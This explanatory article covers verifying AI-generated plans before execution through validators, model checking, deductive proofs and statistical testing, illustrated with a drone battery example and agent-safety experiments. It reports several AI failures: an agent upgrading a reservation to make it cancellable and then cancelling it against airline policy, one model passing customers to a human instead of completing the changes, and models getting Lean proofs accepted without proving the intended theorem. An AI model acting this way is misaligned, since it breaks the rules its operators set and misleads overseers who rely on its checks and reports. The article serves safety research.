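# Verifying AI-generated plans before execution: formal proof, bounded model checking and statistical testing

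## What is checked when a plan is verified before it runs?

An AI planner is a program that works out which actions lead from the present situation to a goal. Some planners search systematically through possible actions, some are language models that write a plan as text, and some are neural networks that choose each action as the situation arises. Verifying a plan means checking it against a precise statement of what must and must not happen. This is done before the first action runs because many actions are hard to undo. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) gives a collision and an unauthorised financial transaction as examples of what a language model can cause once it acts through software tools or robots. Space agencies faced this problem long before language models could plan. *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (Smith, Holzmann and colleagues,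 2005) describes how the planning software aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 expanded high-level goals into detailed actions in flight, and engineers needed assurance that none of the resulting plans would harm the spacecraft or the mission.

Planners have improved quickly, but even good ones still produce bad plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 newly generated planning tasks, some of which need more than a thousand steps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best conventional planner tested solved 234. Because language models don't guarantee valid plans, the experimenters counted a plan as a solution only after VAL, a standard validation program, had accepted it. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), by contrast, four language models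 failed on most tasks of 2 to 30 actions, usually by proposing an action that was impossible at that point. The paper recommends using a validator to block such actions. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) reports that after one attempt at repair, 23% of planning turns still ended in an invalid plan for the open model gpt-oss-20b and 4% did for GPT-5 mini, which is still a high rate if the plan flies an aircraft or moves money.

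### A drone and the basic terms

A drone must complete a route of 14 legs, starting with 100 units of battery. Each attempt at a leg uses 6 units and fails with probability 0.02, independently of all other attempts. After a failure, the drone flies the same leg again, with no limit on the number of repeats. The battery must never fall below 10 units. Someone must decide whether to launch the drone.

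A *model* is the mathematical description of how actions change the world, and those few numbers are nearly one already. A *state* is one complete situation in the model. Two numbers suffice for the drone, the count k of legs completed and the battery level b, so it starts in the state (0, 100). The *state space* is the set of all such situations. An *action* takes the model from one state to another, provided that the action's *preconditions* hold. The drone has a single action, attempting the next leg. Its precondition is that k is below 14, and it has two possible effects:

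- success: (k, b) → (k + 1, b − 6)
- failure: (k, b) → (k, b − 6)

A run is a sequence of states in which each state leads to the next by one of these steps. In the run (0, 100), (1, 94), (1, 88), (2, 82), the drone needed two attempts for its second leg.

Planning researchers usually write this kind of model, which is unrelated to a language model, in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One PDDL file lists the available actions with their preconditions and effects, and another gives the starting state and goal. Corrêa and colleagues illustrate it with a truck that may drive only between connected cities. Checking tools often work on a Kripke structure instead. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) defines this as K = (S, S₀, R, L), where S is a finite set of states, S₀ contains the initial states, R lists the permitted steps from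 state to state, and L labels each state with the elementary facts that hold in it. For the drone, L would attach the fact "battery at least 10" to the state (1, 94), but not to any state where b is 4.

The *specification* states precisely what the plan must always or never do. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Linear temporal logic, the usual notation, writes G for "at every point of the run" and F for "at some point of the run". The drone's safety property is G(b ≥ 10), and its liveness property is F(k = 14).

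Tripakis (2019) points out in *Formal Specification* that a finite run is enough to expose a violated safety property, while a liveness property fails only over an infinite run, because until then the awaited event might still come. This difference disappears for a plan that ends. Dantas and colleagues judge plans on finite runs, where "eventually" means before the plan is over. The difference returns if the plan contains an open-ended loop, such as "fly the leg again until it succeeds".

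A plan is checked only against the requirements in its specification. The drone's specification has no requirements about closed airspace or arrival times, so a plan that ignores both can still pass. In one group of tasks in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, much of the language models' shortfall came from plans that passed validation but had unnecessary steps, or had the right steps in the wrong order.

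*Nondeterminism* means that an action has several possible outcomes and the model attaches no probabilities to them. If the figure 0.02 is deleted from the drone's description and both effects are kept, the model becomes nondeterministic: an attempt may succeed or fail. The model then contains less information, but it also no longer assumes a failure rate of 0.02, which is an advantage if the true rate on a windy day is 0.1.

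A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a plan that violates the specification in the model, and *complete* if it accepts every plan that satisfies it. Suppose a cautious checker assumes that each attempt uses 7 units of the drone's battery instead of 6. It is sound, because it never computes a battery level higher than the one in the model. But it is not complete. On a shorter route of 13 legs, in air so calm that no attempt can fail, it computes a final level of 9 and rejects the plan, although the drone would land with 22. A checker that looks only at the run without failures is complete, because it accepts every plan that is safe in all runs, but it is not sound, because it also accepts plans that one failed attempt would make unsafe. A statistical method is sound if its actual error rate is no higher than its stated one. The terms also apply to planners. A sound planner returns only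 valid plans, and a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists.

### Four objects of checking

The simplest plan to check is a fixed sequence of actions. A checker follows the actions in order, confirming that each one's preconditions hold when its turn comes and that the final state satisfies the goal (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*). Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, give an example from Blocksworld, a standard test domain in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The plan puts block 3 on block 2 in step six and tries to pick up block 2 in step nine. The first eight steps are valid, but the ninth fails because a block can be picked up only when nothing is on it. If every action has exactly one outcome, there is only one run to check,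 and the work grows in proportion to the plan's length.

A plan with branches prescribes different actions for different outcomes, and the checker has to follow every branch. Fourteen actions with two outcomes each allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 runs, and a retry loop makes the number unbounded. Plans for software agents often branch this way. The framework in *Soteria* (2026) checks such plans against formal rules after a language model writes them and before the agent calls any tool.

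A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that picks an action in every state, so the sequence of actions depends on how the world responds. A drone policy might take the battery level, position and wind as inputs and output a heading. Verifying it requires combining the policy with a model of the world and examining what the two can do together from every permitted starting state, because the actions chosen on one flight are evidence only about that flight.

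Verification can also target the domain model, the description of actions from which a planner builds all its plans. If every plan that the model allows is safe, nobody has to check plans individually, which is useful for a spacecraft that must plan far from any engineer. To check a domain model this way, Smith and colleagues wrote the planner's input model in the language of SPIN, a program that explores the runs of a model exhaustively, and formally stated what desirable plans have in common. Until then, engineers had typically tested such planning systems empirically.

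### Violations that no sound planner would produce

A tool that checks a domain model can report violations that no sound planner would produce, as *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) explains. The tool searches for any sequence of actions that breaks the safety property, but a sound planner using the same model returns only sequences that reach its goal.

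In one small example, a microwave oven must never enter an error state. Starting the oven before closing the door causes an error, so the checker reports the one-step sequence "start oven" as a violation. However, the planner's goal is to produce heat, which that sequence does not do. The plan "close door, start oven" reaches the goal without an error.

In a realistic case from the spacecraft work, the planner had to schedule five data-producing activities. The system had two activities that produced data, two that consumed it, and a buffer with room for four blocks. SPIN found a sequence that ran both data-consuming activities first, while the buffer was still empty, and then four data-producing ones. This filled the buffer with nothing left to empty it, so the fifth data-producing activity could not run. Shrinah and Eder object that any sound planner with the goal of scheduling five would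 have discarded this sequence, because it never schedules all five.

False reports of this kind waste the time spent reading them and can also lead to mistakes. A designer who believes one will tighten the domain model to get rid of it, and may forbid behaviour that the mission needs. Engineers busy with impossible sequences may also overlook one that could occur.

Shrinah and Eder's remedy is to give the checker the planner's goal. They define a valid planning counterexample as a sequence of actions that violates the safety property p, reaches the goal g from the given initial state, and contains no shorter subsequence that would also reach the goal. The last condition excludes plans padded with needless actions whose only effect is to cause the violation. To find such sequences, they have the model checker test the property

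¬(F(¬p) ∧ F(g)),

which fails exactly when some run both violates p and reaches g. They also block every further step once g holds, since a planner stops there. If the checker then finds no counterexample, every plan that reaches the goal respects p.

The blocking removes steps after the goal is reached but not needless detours before it, so a reported counterexample may still be a plan that a planner avoiding unnecessary steps would not return. The method's stated scope is also narrower than the original aim, since it covers only one goal and one initial state at a time. It also applies only to planners that never return plans with redundant steps, which soundness alone does not guarantee.

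The argument also depends on the planner being sound. Corrêa and colleagues note that a language model is not, and it may well propose "start oven" with the door open. The unconstrained check then reports a real danger, unless, before execution, a validator rejects plans that miss the goal.

### Three regimes

Formal proof covers every behaviour of the model. It can be a completed exhaustive search or a machine-checked argument. Many such arguments rest on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds throughout. For the drone, a proof would have to show that G(b ≥ 10) holds for every pattern of failed attempts, however improbable. If the property is false, a search can produce a *counterexample*, a run that violates it.

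In bounded model checking, the user sets a limit, usually a number of steps. A program turns the statement "some run within this limit violates the specification" into a logical formula, and a solver looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a counterexample. If there are none, the plan has no violations within the limit, but violations are still possible beyond it. For example, a user could allow the drone a certain number of failed attempts and check whether any arrangement of that many failures drains the battery too far.

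In statistical testing, the tester runs the plan many times under randomly sampled conditions, usually in a simulator, and counts the violations. The result is an interval for the probability of failure. Its *confidence level* is how often intervals built this way contain the true probability, and its *error margin* is half its width. When the runs come from a formal model, the method is usually called statistical model checking. For the drone, statistical testing estimates the share of flights that take the battery below 10, and this estimate requires the figure 0.02.

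### A language model's opinion of a plan

A check that takes less effort than any of these is to ask a language model, perhaps the one that wrote the plan, whether the plan is correct. The early objection was that the answers were poor. When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge Blocksworld plans, it accepted 64 of the 345 wrong ones, or 18.55%. Letting GPT-4 criticise and revise its own plans raised the share of solved tasks from 40% to 55%. When VAL judged the plans instead and reported the first error each time, the share reached 87%.

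That objection is now much weaker. Bohnet and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to go through its plan action by action, test each action's preconditions and write down the resulting state, and they took a majority vote over five such critiques. On Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% reached when VAL checked the plans instead. The gap was wider on tasks with up to seven blocks and no vote, where self-critique reached 79.5% and VAL 92.7%. The most common mistake in self-critique was accepting a wrong plan, which is the error that matters for safety.

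Ramani and colleagues report that GPT-5's direct verdicts on plans from PlanBench, a planning benchmark, were right 99.59% of the time. When GPT-5 instead translated each plan into a formal model and a model checker gave the verdict, accuracy fell to 95.89%, even excluding the 6.87% of cases that yielded no verdict. Across a wider range of tasks, however, the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that self-correction without outside help has mixed and often negative effects, while external or stronger feedback improved results in every comparison it lists.

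High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a particular plan is valid. A proof follows from the model by rules that anyone can recheck. A bounded search has a known limit, and a statistical test has an error rate computed from runs of the plan being tested. The 99.59% accuracy was measured across PlanBench's plans. About one in 290 of the plans that GPT-5 accepted there was invalid, and no one could tell which from its verdicts alone. The rate may be quite different for other kinds of plans.

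One could measure the judge's error rate on a sample of plans like those it will judge in use. The estimate would hold as long as the plans keep coming from the same source, but not if a planner revises each plan until the judge approves, because this selects for plans that exploit the judge's mistakes. Dantas and colleagues add that a model that generates unsafe plans can also justify them when it criticises its own work. A language model judge is still useful for quickly discarding bad plans before a slower check.

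## What does a formal proof establish about a plan, and what does it cost?

A formal proof covers every run the model allows, but not anything the model leaves out. A validator can produce such a proof by following a fixed plan action by action, and a model checker can do it by visiting every reachable state of a finite model. A deductive verifier instead shows that no step can break a chosen condition, without visiting the states.

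### Following a fixed plan

For a fixed plan whose actions each have one outcome, following its single run to the end is already a complete proof. The validator VAL does this for plans in PDDL. A state in PDDL is the set of facts that are true at that moment. An action can run in state s if s contains every fact that the action requires and none that it forbids. The next state is

s′ = (s \ Eff⁻) ∪ Eff⁺,

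where Eff⁻ contains the facts that the action makes false and Eff⁺ those that it makes true.

*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Spanner, a standard test domain. Bob must walk along a one-way path from a shed to a gate and tighten two loose nuts there. One spanner lies at each of two places on the way, and a spanner becomes useless after tightening one nut. A correct plan consists of three walks, two pickups and two tightenings. For the first walk, the validator confirms that Bob is at the shed and that a link leads to the next location. It then deletes the fact "Bob is at the shed" and adds Bob's new position. If a plan leaves out one pickup, the validator accepts every action up to the second tightening, then rejects the plan because Bob's only spanner no longer works.

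VAL is an ordinary program, so a bug in it could let a bad plan through. As Stein and colleagues recount, Abdulaziz and Lammich reduced this risk in 2018 with a formally verified validator. They defined what a basic part of PDDL means in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program for writing proofs that a computer can check), and derived the validator from that definition. Later work applied the approach to whole planners. Other researchers have planners output a certificate with their answer, such as that a task has no solution, so that an independent program can check the answer without relying on the planner.

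A validator's verdict holds for one starting state and one outcome per action. For the drone, it covers only the flight without failures, which ends with 16 units of battery.

### Searching every reachable state

A model checker can handle actions with several outcomes. It keeps a list of states to explore, starting with the initial state. It takes a state from the list, computes every state that one step can lead to, and tests each against the safety property. It then adds any states it has not reached before to the list. If the list runs out, no reachable state violates the property. If a state fails the test, the steps that led to it form a counterexample.

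This search finds a counterexample in the drone's original plan. With no failures, the drone makes fourteen attempts, which bring the battery from 100 down to 16. One failure requires a fifteenth attempt, which leaves exactly 10 and is still allowed, but a second failure requires a sixteenth, which leaves 4, below the allowed minimum. Nobody could prove this plan safe, even if the probability of failure were one in a billion instead of 0.02. To get a proof, the operator has to change either the plan or the model.

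Suppose the operator changes the plan so that the drone checks its battery before each attempt, flies only if the level is at least 16, and otherwise lands where it is. For simplicity, landing uses no battery in the model. The model checker can now finish its search, because only 135 combinations of legs completed and battery level are reachable, and none has a level below 10. This proves that the battery stays at 10 or above for a route of 14 legs and a starting level of 100. A longer route or a starting level of 98 requires a new search.

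Smith and colleagues used SPIN in this way on the planning models of a spacecraft. A more recent tool, VeriPlan, uses the model checker PRISM to check a language model's schedules against rules in linear temporal logic. *Soteria* points out that VeriPlan accepts only flat lists of steps, with no branches for different outcomes.

### Proving an invariant

A deductive verifier can prove the guarded drone plan safe without listing any states. It takes the condition b ≥ 10 as a candidate invariant and checks three statements:

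- At the start: 100 ≥ 10.
- After an attempt: if b ≥ 10 and b ≥ 16, then b − 6 ≥ 10.
- After a landing: if b ≥ 10 and b < 16, then b ≥ 10.

Statements like these are *verification conditions*: logical formulas that together imply that the plan satisfies its specification. All three are true, so the battery never falls below 10. The number of legs doesn't appear in them, so the proof holds equally for 14 legs and for 14,000. It also holds for any starting level of at least 10. (Where states are continuous, a barrier certificate plays a similar role.)

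Without the guard, the second statement becomes "if b ≥ 10, then b − 6 ≥ 10", which is false when b is 12. However, a safe plan can also have a false verification condition. If the air is so calm that no attempt can fail, the unguarded drone always lands with 16 units, but the second statement is still false at b = 12, a level the drone never reaches. The condition b ≥ 10 holds throughout the flight, but knowing only that it holds before a step isn't enough to prove that it holds afterward.

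A stronger invariant, b = 100 − 6k and k ≤ 14, solves this by linking the battery to the drone's progress. A successful attempt raises k by one and lowers b by six, so the equation still holds afterwards. The drone flies only when k is below 14, so k never exceeds 14. The equation and this limit on k imply b ≥ 16. Finding a strong enough invariant is often the hardest part of deductive verification, and no procedure finds one in every case.

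The guard also has a drawback, because the drone can no longer keep trying until it delivers. If two of the first fifteen attempts fail, the drone lands with 10 units before completing its last leg, so the liveness property F(k = 14) is false. The original plan would have broken the battery limit on exactly these flights. The guarded plan still satisfies a weaker liveness property, that every flight ends either at the destination or in an early landing. This holds because each attempt uses 6 units, so the guard allows at most fifteen attempts from a full battery. The specification should include some property of this kind, since a drone that never took off would also keep its battery above 10.

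### Proofs for agents that call software tools

*Soteria*, which researchers at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake published in November 2026, applies deduction to language model agents. One of its test domains is airline customer service, where the agent can use software tools to look up, change and cancel reservations. The airline's policy allows a cancellation only under certain conditions, but the cancellation tool doesn't enforce them.

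The specification contains two kinds of rules. A tool's *contract* is a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its output. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. *Policy specifications* are logical formulas about the whole sequence of calls. One of them requires that before every cancellation, the agent has called a tool that confirmed no flights on the same reservation have already been flown.

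The language model has to write its plan as a *guarded transition system*, a diagram whose nodes are stages of the procedure and whose arrows are tool calls. Each arrow has a guard, a condition that must hold before the agent may take it. In one example, the plan for cancelling a reservation looks up the booking and computes how many hours ago the customer made it. The plan cancels the reservation if the answer is 24 or less, and otherwise stops.

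The verifier then moves through the diagram with formulas instead of concrete values. At each stage s it computes a *symbolic state* Σ(s), a formula that describes all the values the plan's variables could have there. To follow an arrow, it adds the arrow's guard and the postcondition of the tool the arrow calls. Where several arrows meet, it joins their formulas with "or". One formula covers every possible age of the booking, so the verifier doesn't have to try 1 hour, 2 hours and so on.

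From these formulas it generates verification conditions for three checks and sends them to Dafny, an automatic program verifier:

- **Tool contracts.** Every call must meet the tool's precondition P. For a call under guard g with arguments v, the condition is Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v).
- **Progress.** Every stage must be reachable, so Σ(s) must be satisfiable. At least one way forward must always be open, so Σ(s) ⇒ (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ) must hold for the guards leading out of the stage.
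- **Policy compliance.** Every path through the plan must obey every policy specification. The verifier keeps a log of each path's tool calls, with their order, inputs and results, and records which results each variable came from. It tests the rules against this log wherever the plan can end.

The example plan passes the progress check, since every booking is either at most 24 hours old or older than that. It fails the policy check, because the log contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights. Dafny reports the broken rule to the language model, which gets up to eight more attempts to repair its plan.

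Large plans are easier to verify in parts. The system has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds, each verified in advance. A larger plan can use a sub-plan as if it were a single tool, and the verifier relies on the sub-plan's contract without checking its steps again. With GPT-5.4-mini as the language model, 65 of 68 plans (95.6%) passed verification within the allowed attempts when sub-plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 (63.3%) when they were not.

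The verifier rejects any plan that contains a loop, so it doesn't have to search for invariants. It would reject the guarded drone's retry loop, although a planner could write the loop out as fifteen separate attempts. The proof also assumes that the tools behave as their contracts state. If a tool returns a result that violates its contract, the system stops the task because its proofs may no longer apply.

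### What the proofs added in practice

The experiments covered 207 tasks: 50 in airline service, 114 in retail service, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer computer tasks such as editing files. Four language models each worked on the tasks with *Soteria*, with no safeguards, and with each of three existing safeguards. Of these, NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge every action, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check actions against formal rules as the agent works. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any rule.

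| Success rate: best alternative → *Soteria* | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

With *Soteria*, no model broke a rule on any task, while the best alternative kept 93% of tasks free of violations. In one airline task, GPT-5.4-mini, running without safeguards, upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it without checking whether any of the flights had already been flown. The model received full credit on the benchmark because the reservation was cancelled in the end.

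The perfect record is largely a result of the system's design. Besides verifying plans, the system checks each tool call against the rules just before execution and blocks any that would break one. The experimenters counted violations of those same rules. While auditing the results, they also corrected some rules and added missing ones. The record therefore shows that the enforcement works, but it is weaker evidence that the rules match the airline's policy.

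The experimenters added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks to measure how much each contributed. With unverified plans and no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations and Gemini 3 Flash committed 27. Verifying the plans reduced these numbers only to 10 and 24. Adding sub-plans changed them to 12 and 22, and then adding the monitor reduced both to zero.

Verification alone had so little effect because the proof is about the plan, and the language model that carries out the plan can depart from it. Also, if a plan still fails verification after the last repair attempt, the system uses the best partly verified version. The drop of three violations may be due to chance, since the number of violations had a standard deviation of 4.2 across five runs of GPT-5.4-mini without safeguards.

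A stricter mode closes this gap by running only fully verified plans and blocking every call that the plan doesn't allow at that point. The proof then covers what the agent does as well as what it planned. But this mode also blocks harmless requests. For example, if a customer cancelling one reservation asks to see another, the agent can't look it up.

A monitor can block a forbidden call, but it can't make the agent perform a required one later. For example, one Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The verifier can confirm in advance that every successful path through the plan includes this read.

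Plans also helped the models finish their work, which explains part of the higher success rates. On retail tasks without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 often collected all the necessary information and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with all of them when it had a plan. This benefit comes from having a plan, whether or not anyone has proved it correct.

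The gain in success rate over the best alternative is less certain than it appears in the table. In five runs on the airline tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini and only three repair attempts, the success rate averaged 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The difference in violations was much clearer, with none compared with an average of 4.4 per run for AgentSpec.

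Writing the rules took a few hours for each benchmark, mostly spent reading the policy and checking formulas that a language model had drafted. The airline policy became 24 formulas, the retail policy 33 and the Toolathlon rules 41. On the airline tasks, the median planning time per conversation turn ranged from 0.4 to 2.7 seconds, depending on the model, and 99% of turns took less than 8 seconds. The system writes a new plan at every turn, which raised the cost per airline task from $0.03 to $0.13 for GPT-5.4-mini and from $0.32 to $0.80 for Claude Opus 4.6. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan each, and their cost fell for all four models because the agents wasted fewer steps. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from $0.97 to $0.43 per task.

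### One proof for every task in a domain

Another way to save effort is to prove that the program producing the plans is correct. A *generalized plan* is a program that takes any task from a domain and returns a plan for it. In the Spanner domain, the strategy is to walk from the shed to the gate, pick up every spanner on the way, and use a different one for each nut. Language models could write such programs in Python, and in 14 domains the programs solved every test task, but only manual analysis could show whether they would solve all other tasks.

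Stein and colleagues automated that last step. The theorem to prove is that, for every starting state and goal that meet the domain's constraints, the program returns a plan whose actions can be carried out in order and achieve the goal. This covers infinitely many tasks. The constraints are necessary because if there could be fewer spanners than nuts, some tasks would have no solution and the theorem would be false.

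An ordinary program first translates the PDDL description into Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then writes the generalized plan in Lean, and VAL checks the plans that the generalized plan produces for six small tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol then writes a proof of the theorem, and Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every step of a proof, accepts or rejects it. If the kernel rejects the proof, the model gets the error message and tries again.

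This produced accepted proofs for 12 of 13 domains. In seven, the model wrote the whole proof at once and needed two to four versions. In the other six, it output a message that the proof was too complex to write at once. It then wrote a sketch made of smaller claims and proved and repaired each one separately, which worked for five of the six. The sixth, Transport, has no proof, although its generalized plan solved every task in the easy and medium test sets. The programs and proofs took 9 to 54 minutes per domain, and about 30 minutes for Blocksworld. Previous automatic proofs had covered only simple cases, such as clearing a single block in Blocksworld.

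People still wrote the constraints and some invariants, such as "every nut is either tightened or loose", so the model didn't have to discover them. The strategies came from earlier work, and the researchers checked and sometimes revised them. The researchers also left out two domains where it is hard to state which tasks are solvable, and one where language models struggle to find a general strategy. The result therefore shows that a language model can prove a known strategy correct, which is easier than finding one and proving it.

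With such a proof, nobody has to validate individual plans in that domain, only check that each new task meets the constraints. The theorem guarantees only that plans reach the goal, so a safety property like the drone's battery limit would need a separate theorem. The translation also handles only actions with a single outcome, so it can't represent a drone whose actions can fail.

### Why a language model can write the proof

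A program can check a language model's proof about a plan, whereas the model's opinion of the plan guarantees nothing. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. The checker is small and itself verified, so it is very unlikely to accept an invalid proof.

This argument assumes that the checker receives the right theorem. Stein and colleagues note that language models sometimes get Lean code accepted without proving the intended result. A model can add an assumption that makes the theorem easier, redefine a term in it, rely on an unjustified axiom, or exploit features of Lean that bypass the kernel. To prevent this, the experimenters confirmed that the final file contained the original theorem word for word and rejected code that changed Lean's notation.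 They also allowed only the standard axioms and rebuilt and rechecked every finished proof from scratch. Anyone who accepts machine-written proofs about plans needs similar precautions, and the theorem has to come from someone other than the model that proves it.

### From person-years to minutes

Formal proof got its reputation for requiring extreme effort from projects such as seL4, the verified core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of program code. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about 435 lines of verified code per person-year. At that rate, proofs made sense only for small, rarely changed programs that many people depend on, and were impractical for a plan that an agent uses once.

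Language models have reduced the human effort that formal proof requires. In its *lf-lean* project, Theorem, a formal verification company, translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof assistant to another. This took about two person-days of human effort, compared with the company's estimate of 2.75 person-years by hand. Translating existing material is easier than proving something new, but Theorem and Anthropic have since produced new proofs on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries.

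The libraries already had fuzz tests, programs that feed a library random inputs to make it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an automatic procedure turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure, whereas fuzzing tries only some of those inputs. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

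These proofs are much longer than seL4's, but most of them establish less. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification prescribes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs show that the programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. A library could pass and still compute wrong answers. The guarantee also applies only to 239 specific test programs, not to software that uses a library in ways those programs don't. In one case, according to OpenNET, Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard.

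The proofs also assume that programs are compiled for RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design, with a small version of the standard C library. Most people run these libraries on more complicated x86 or ARM processors. Leip (2026) reports in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that a routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V setting and 316 in the version that an x86 machine selected. Even so, a project that began in mid-September 2026 had proved a security property of a complete x86 program by the end of October, with AI models doing much of the work under expert guidance. That proof has its own assumptions, including a specific processor and no outside interference with the program.

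Results like these matter for plans because a proof about a plan assumes that the plan's tools work as specified. The verifier in *Soteria* assumes that the cancellation tool meets its contract, and proving that too is more realistic now that software proofs take less effort. The proof would have to show that the tool cancels the right reservation, not just that it never crashes, which is closer to what Claude proved about zlib.

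When proofs become easier to produce, people are left with a different kind of work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a company that sells formal verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. In the experiments on plans, people did spend their time on this work, reading an airline's policy clause by clause and stating which Spanner tasks count as valid. The drone's proof is only three one-line formulas, but before relying on it, the operator would still have to measure how much battery an attempt and a landing use, and decide whether the drone may land anywhere along its route.

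## What does bounded model checking establish, and what lies beyond the bound?

Bounded model checking establishes that no run of a model violates the specification within a stated limit. It needs no invariant and doesn't have to visit states one by one. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced the method in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999). Model checkers of the time stored large sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), compact graphs that could still outgrow the available memory. Bounded model checking replaced these graphs with one logical formula and a general-purpose solver.

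### Unrolling a plan into a formula

To build the formula, the checker copies the model's step relation R once for each step up to the limit n. (Most texts call the limit k, but here k already counts the drone's completed legs.) If sᵢ is the state after i steps and p is the safety property, the formula is

Init(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ R(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ R(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ∧ (¬p(s₀) ∨ ¬p(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬p(sₙ)).

Init(s₀) requires the run to start in an initial state. Each R requires the model to allow the corresponding step, and the final bracket requires at least one state to violate p. Any solution is therefore a counterexample that gives every state in the run.

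There are two kinds of solver. A SAT solver accepts only variables that are true or false, so the checker has to encode a battery level as a string of bits. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") also handles integers and other data types, so the checker can write the battery's arithmetic directly. For the drone's original plan, which keeps flying until the route is complete, the parts of the formula are:

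- Init: k₀ = 0 and b₀ = 100
- R: kᵢ < 14, bᵢ₊₁ = bᵢ − 6, and kᵢ₊₁ equals either kᵢ + 1 or kᵢ
- ¬p: bᵢ < 10

With n = 15 the formula has no solution, because fifteen attempts leave exactly 10 units. With n = 16 it has many. In one of them, the first two attempts fail and the next thirteen succeed, which puts the drone in state (13, 10). It still has a leg to fly, and the sixteenth attempt takes the battery down to 4 units. An operator who stopped at n = 15 would have correctly found no violation within that bound, even though the plan is unsafe.

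A formula for runs of n steps can miss violations in runs that end earlier. For example, a drone that never fails finishes after 14 attempts, so the formula for n = 16 leaves out its run and any violation in it. Checkers avoid this by trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, or by adding an idle step that a finished run can repeat without changing anything.

In 1992, Henry Kautz and Bart Selman had proposed using nearly the same formula to find plans. In their method, planning as satisfiability, the last part of the formula requires the goal instead of a violation, and the solution is a plan. A bounded model checker therefore works like a planner whose goal is a violation. A planner's solver chooses the actions, but when the plan is already written, the actions are fixed and the solver chooses whatever the plan doesn't control, such as which attempts fail or what a sensor reads.

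The formula grows in proportion to n, but the time to solve it can grow much faster. A solver can often reject a bad plan quickly because it needs to find only one violation, but accepting a good plan can be slow because the solver must rule out every possible violation.

Bounded search can also find violations of liveness properties, although only infinite runs violate them. In a finite model, an infinite run must revisit some state. The solver therefore looks for a finite run that leads into a loop on which the awaited event never happens. Suppose the operator removes the battery from the drone's model and keeps only k. A failed attempt then leads back to the same state, so a limit of one step is enough to find a run that repeats the first leg forever.

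### When a bounded result covers every run

The guarded drone, which lands when its battery is below 16, makes at most fifteen attempts and one landing. A bounded search with a limit of 16 steps therefore covers all its runs and is as conclusive as the exhaustive search of its 135 reachable combinations. A bounded search can also be conclusive for any finite plan without loops. Branches multiply the number of runs, but no run is longer than the plan's longest branch, so a limit of that length covers them all.

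For a plan with open-ended loops, the checker needs a *completeness threshold*. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) defines this as a number n such that, if the property holds for the first n steps of every run, it holds for all runs without limit. *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) gives thresholds for two common properties:

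- For G(p), the threshold is the model's *diameter*, the largest number of steps that separates any two states by the shortest route. If a bad state is reachable at all, a run no longer than this reaches it.
- For F(p), it is the *recurrence diameter*, the length of the longest run that never repeats a state. A run that avoids p for longer than this has entered a loop and can avoid p forever.

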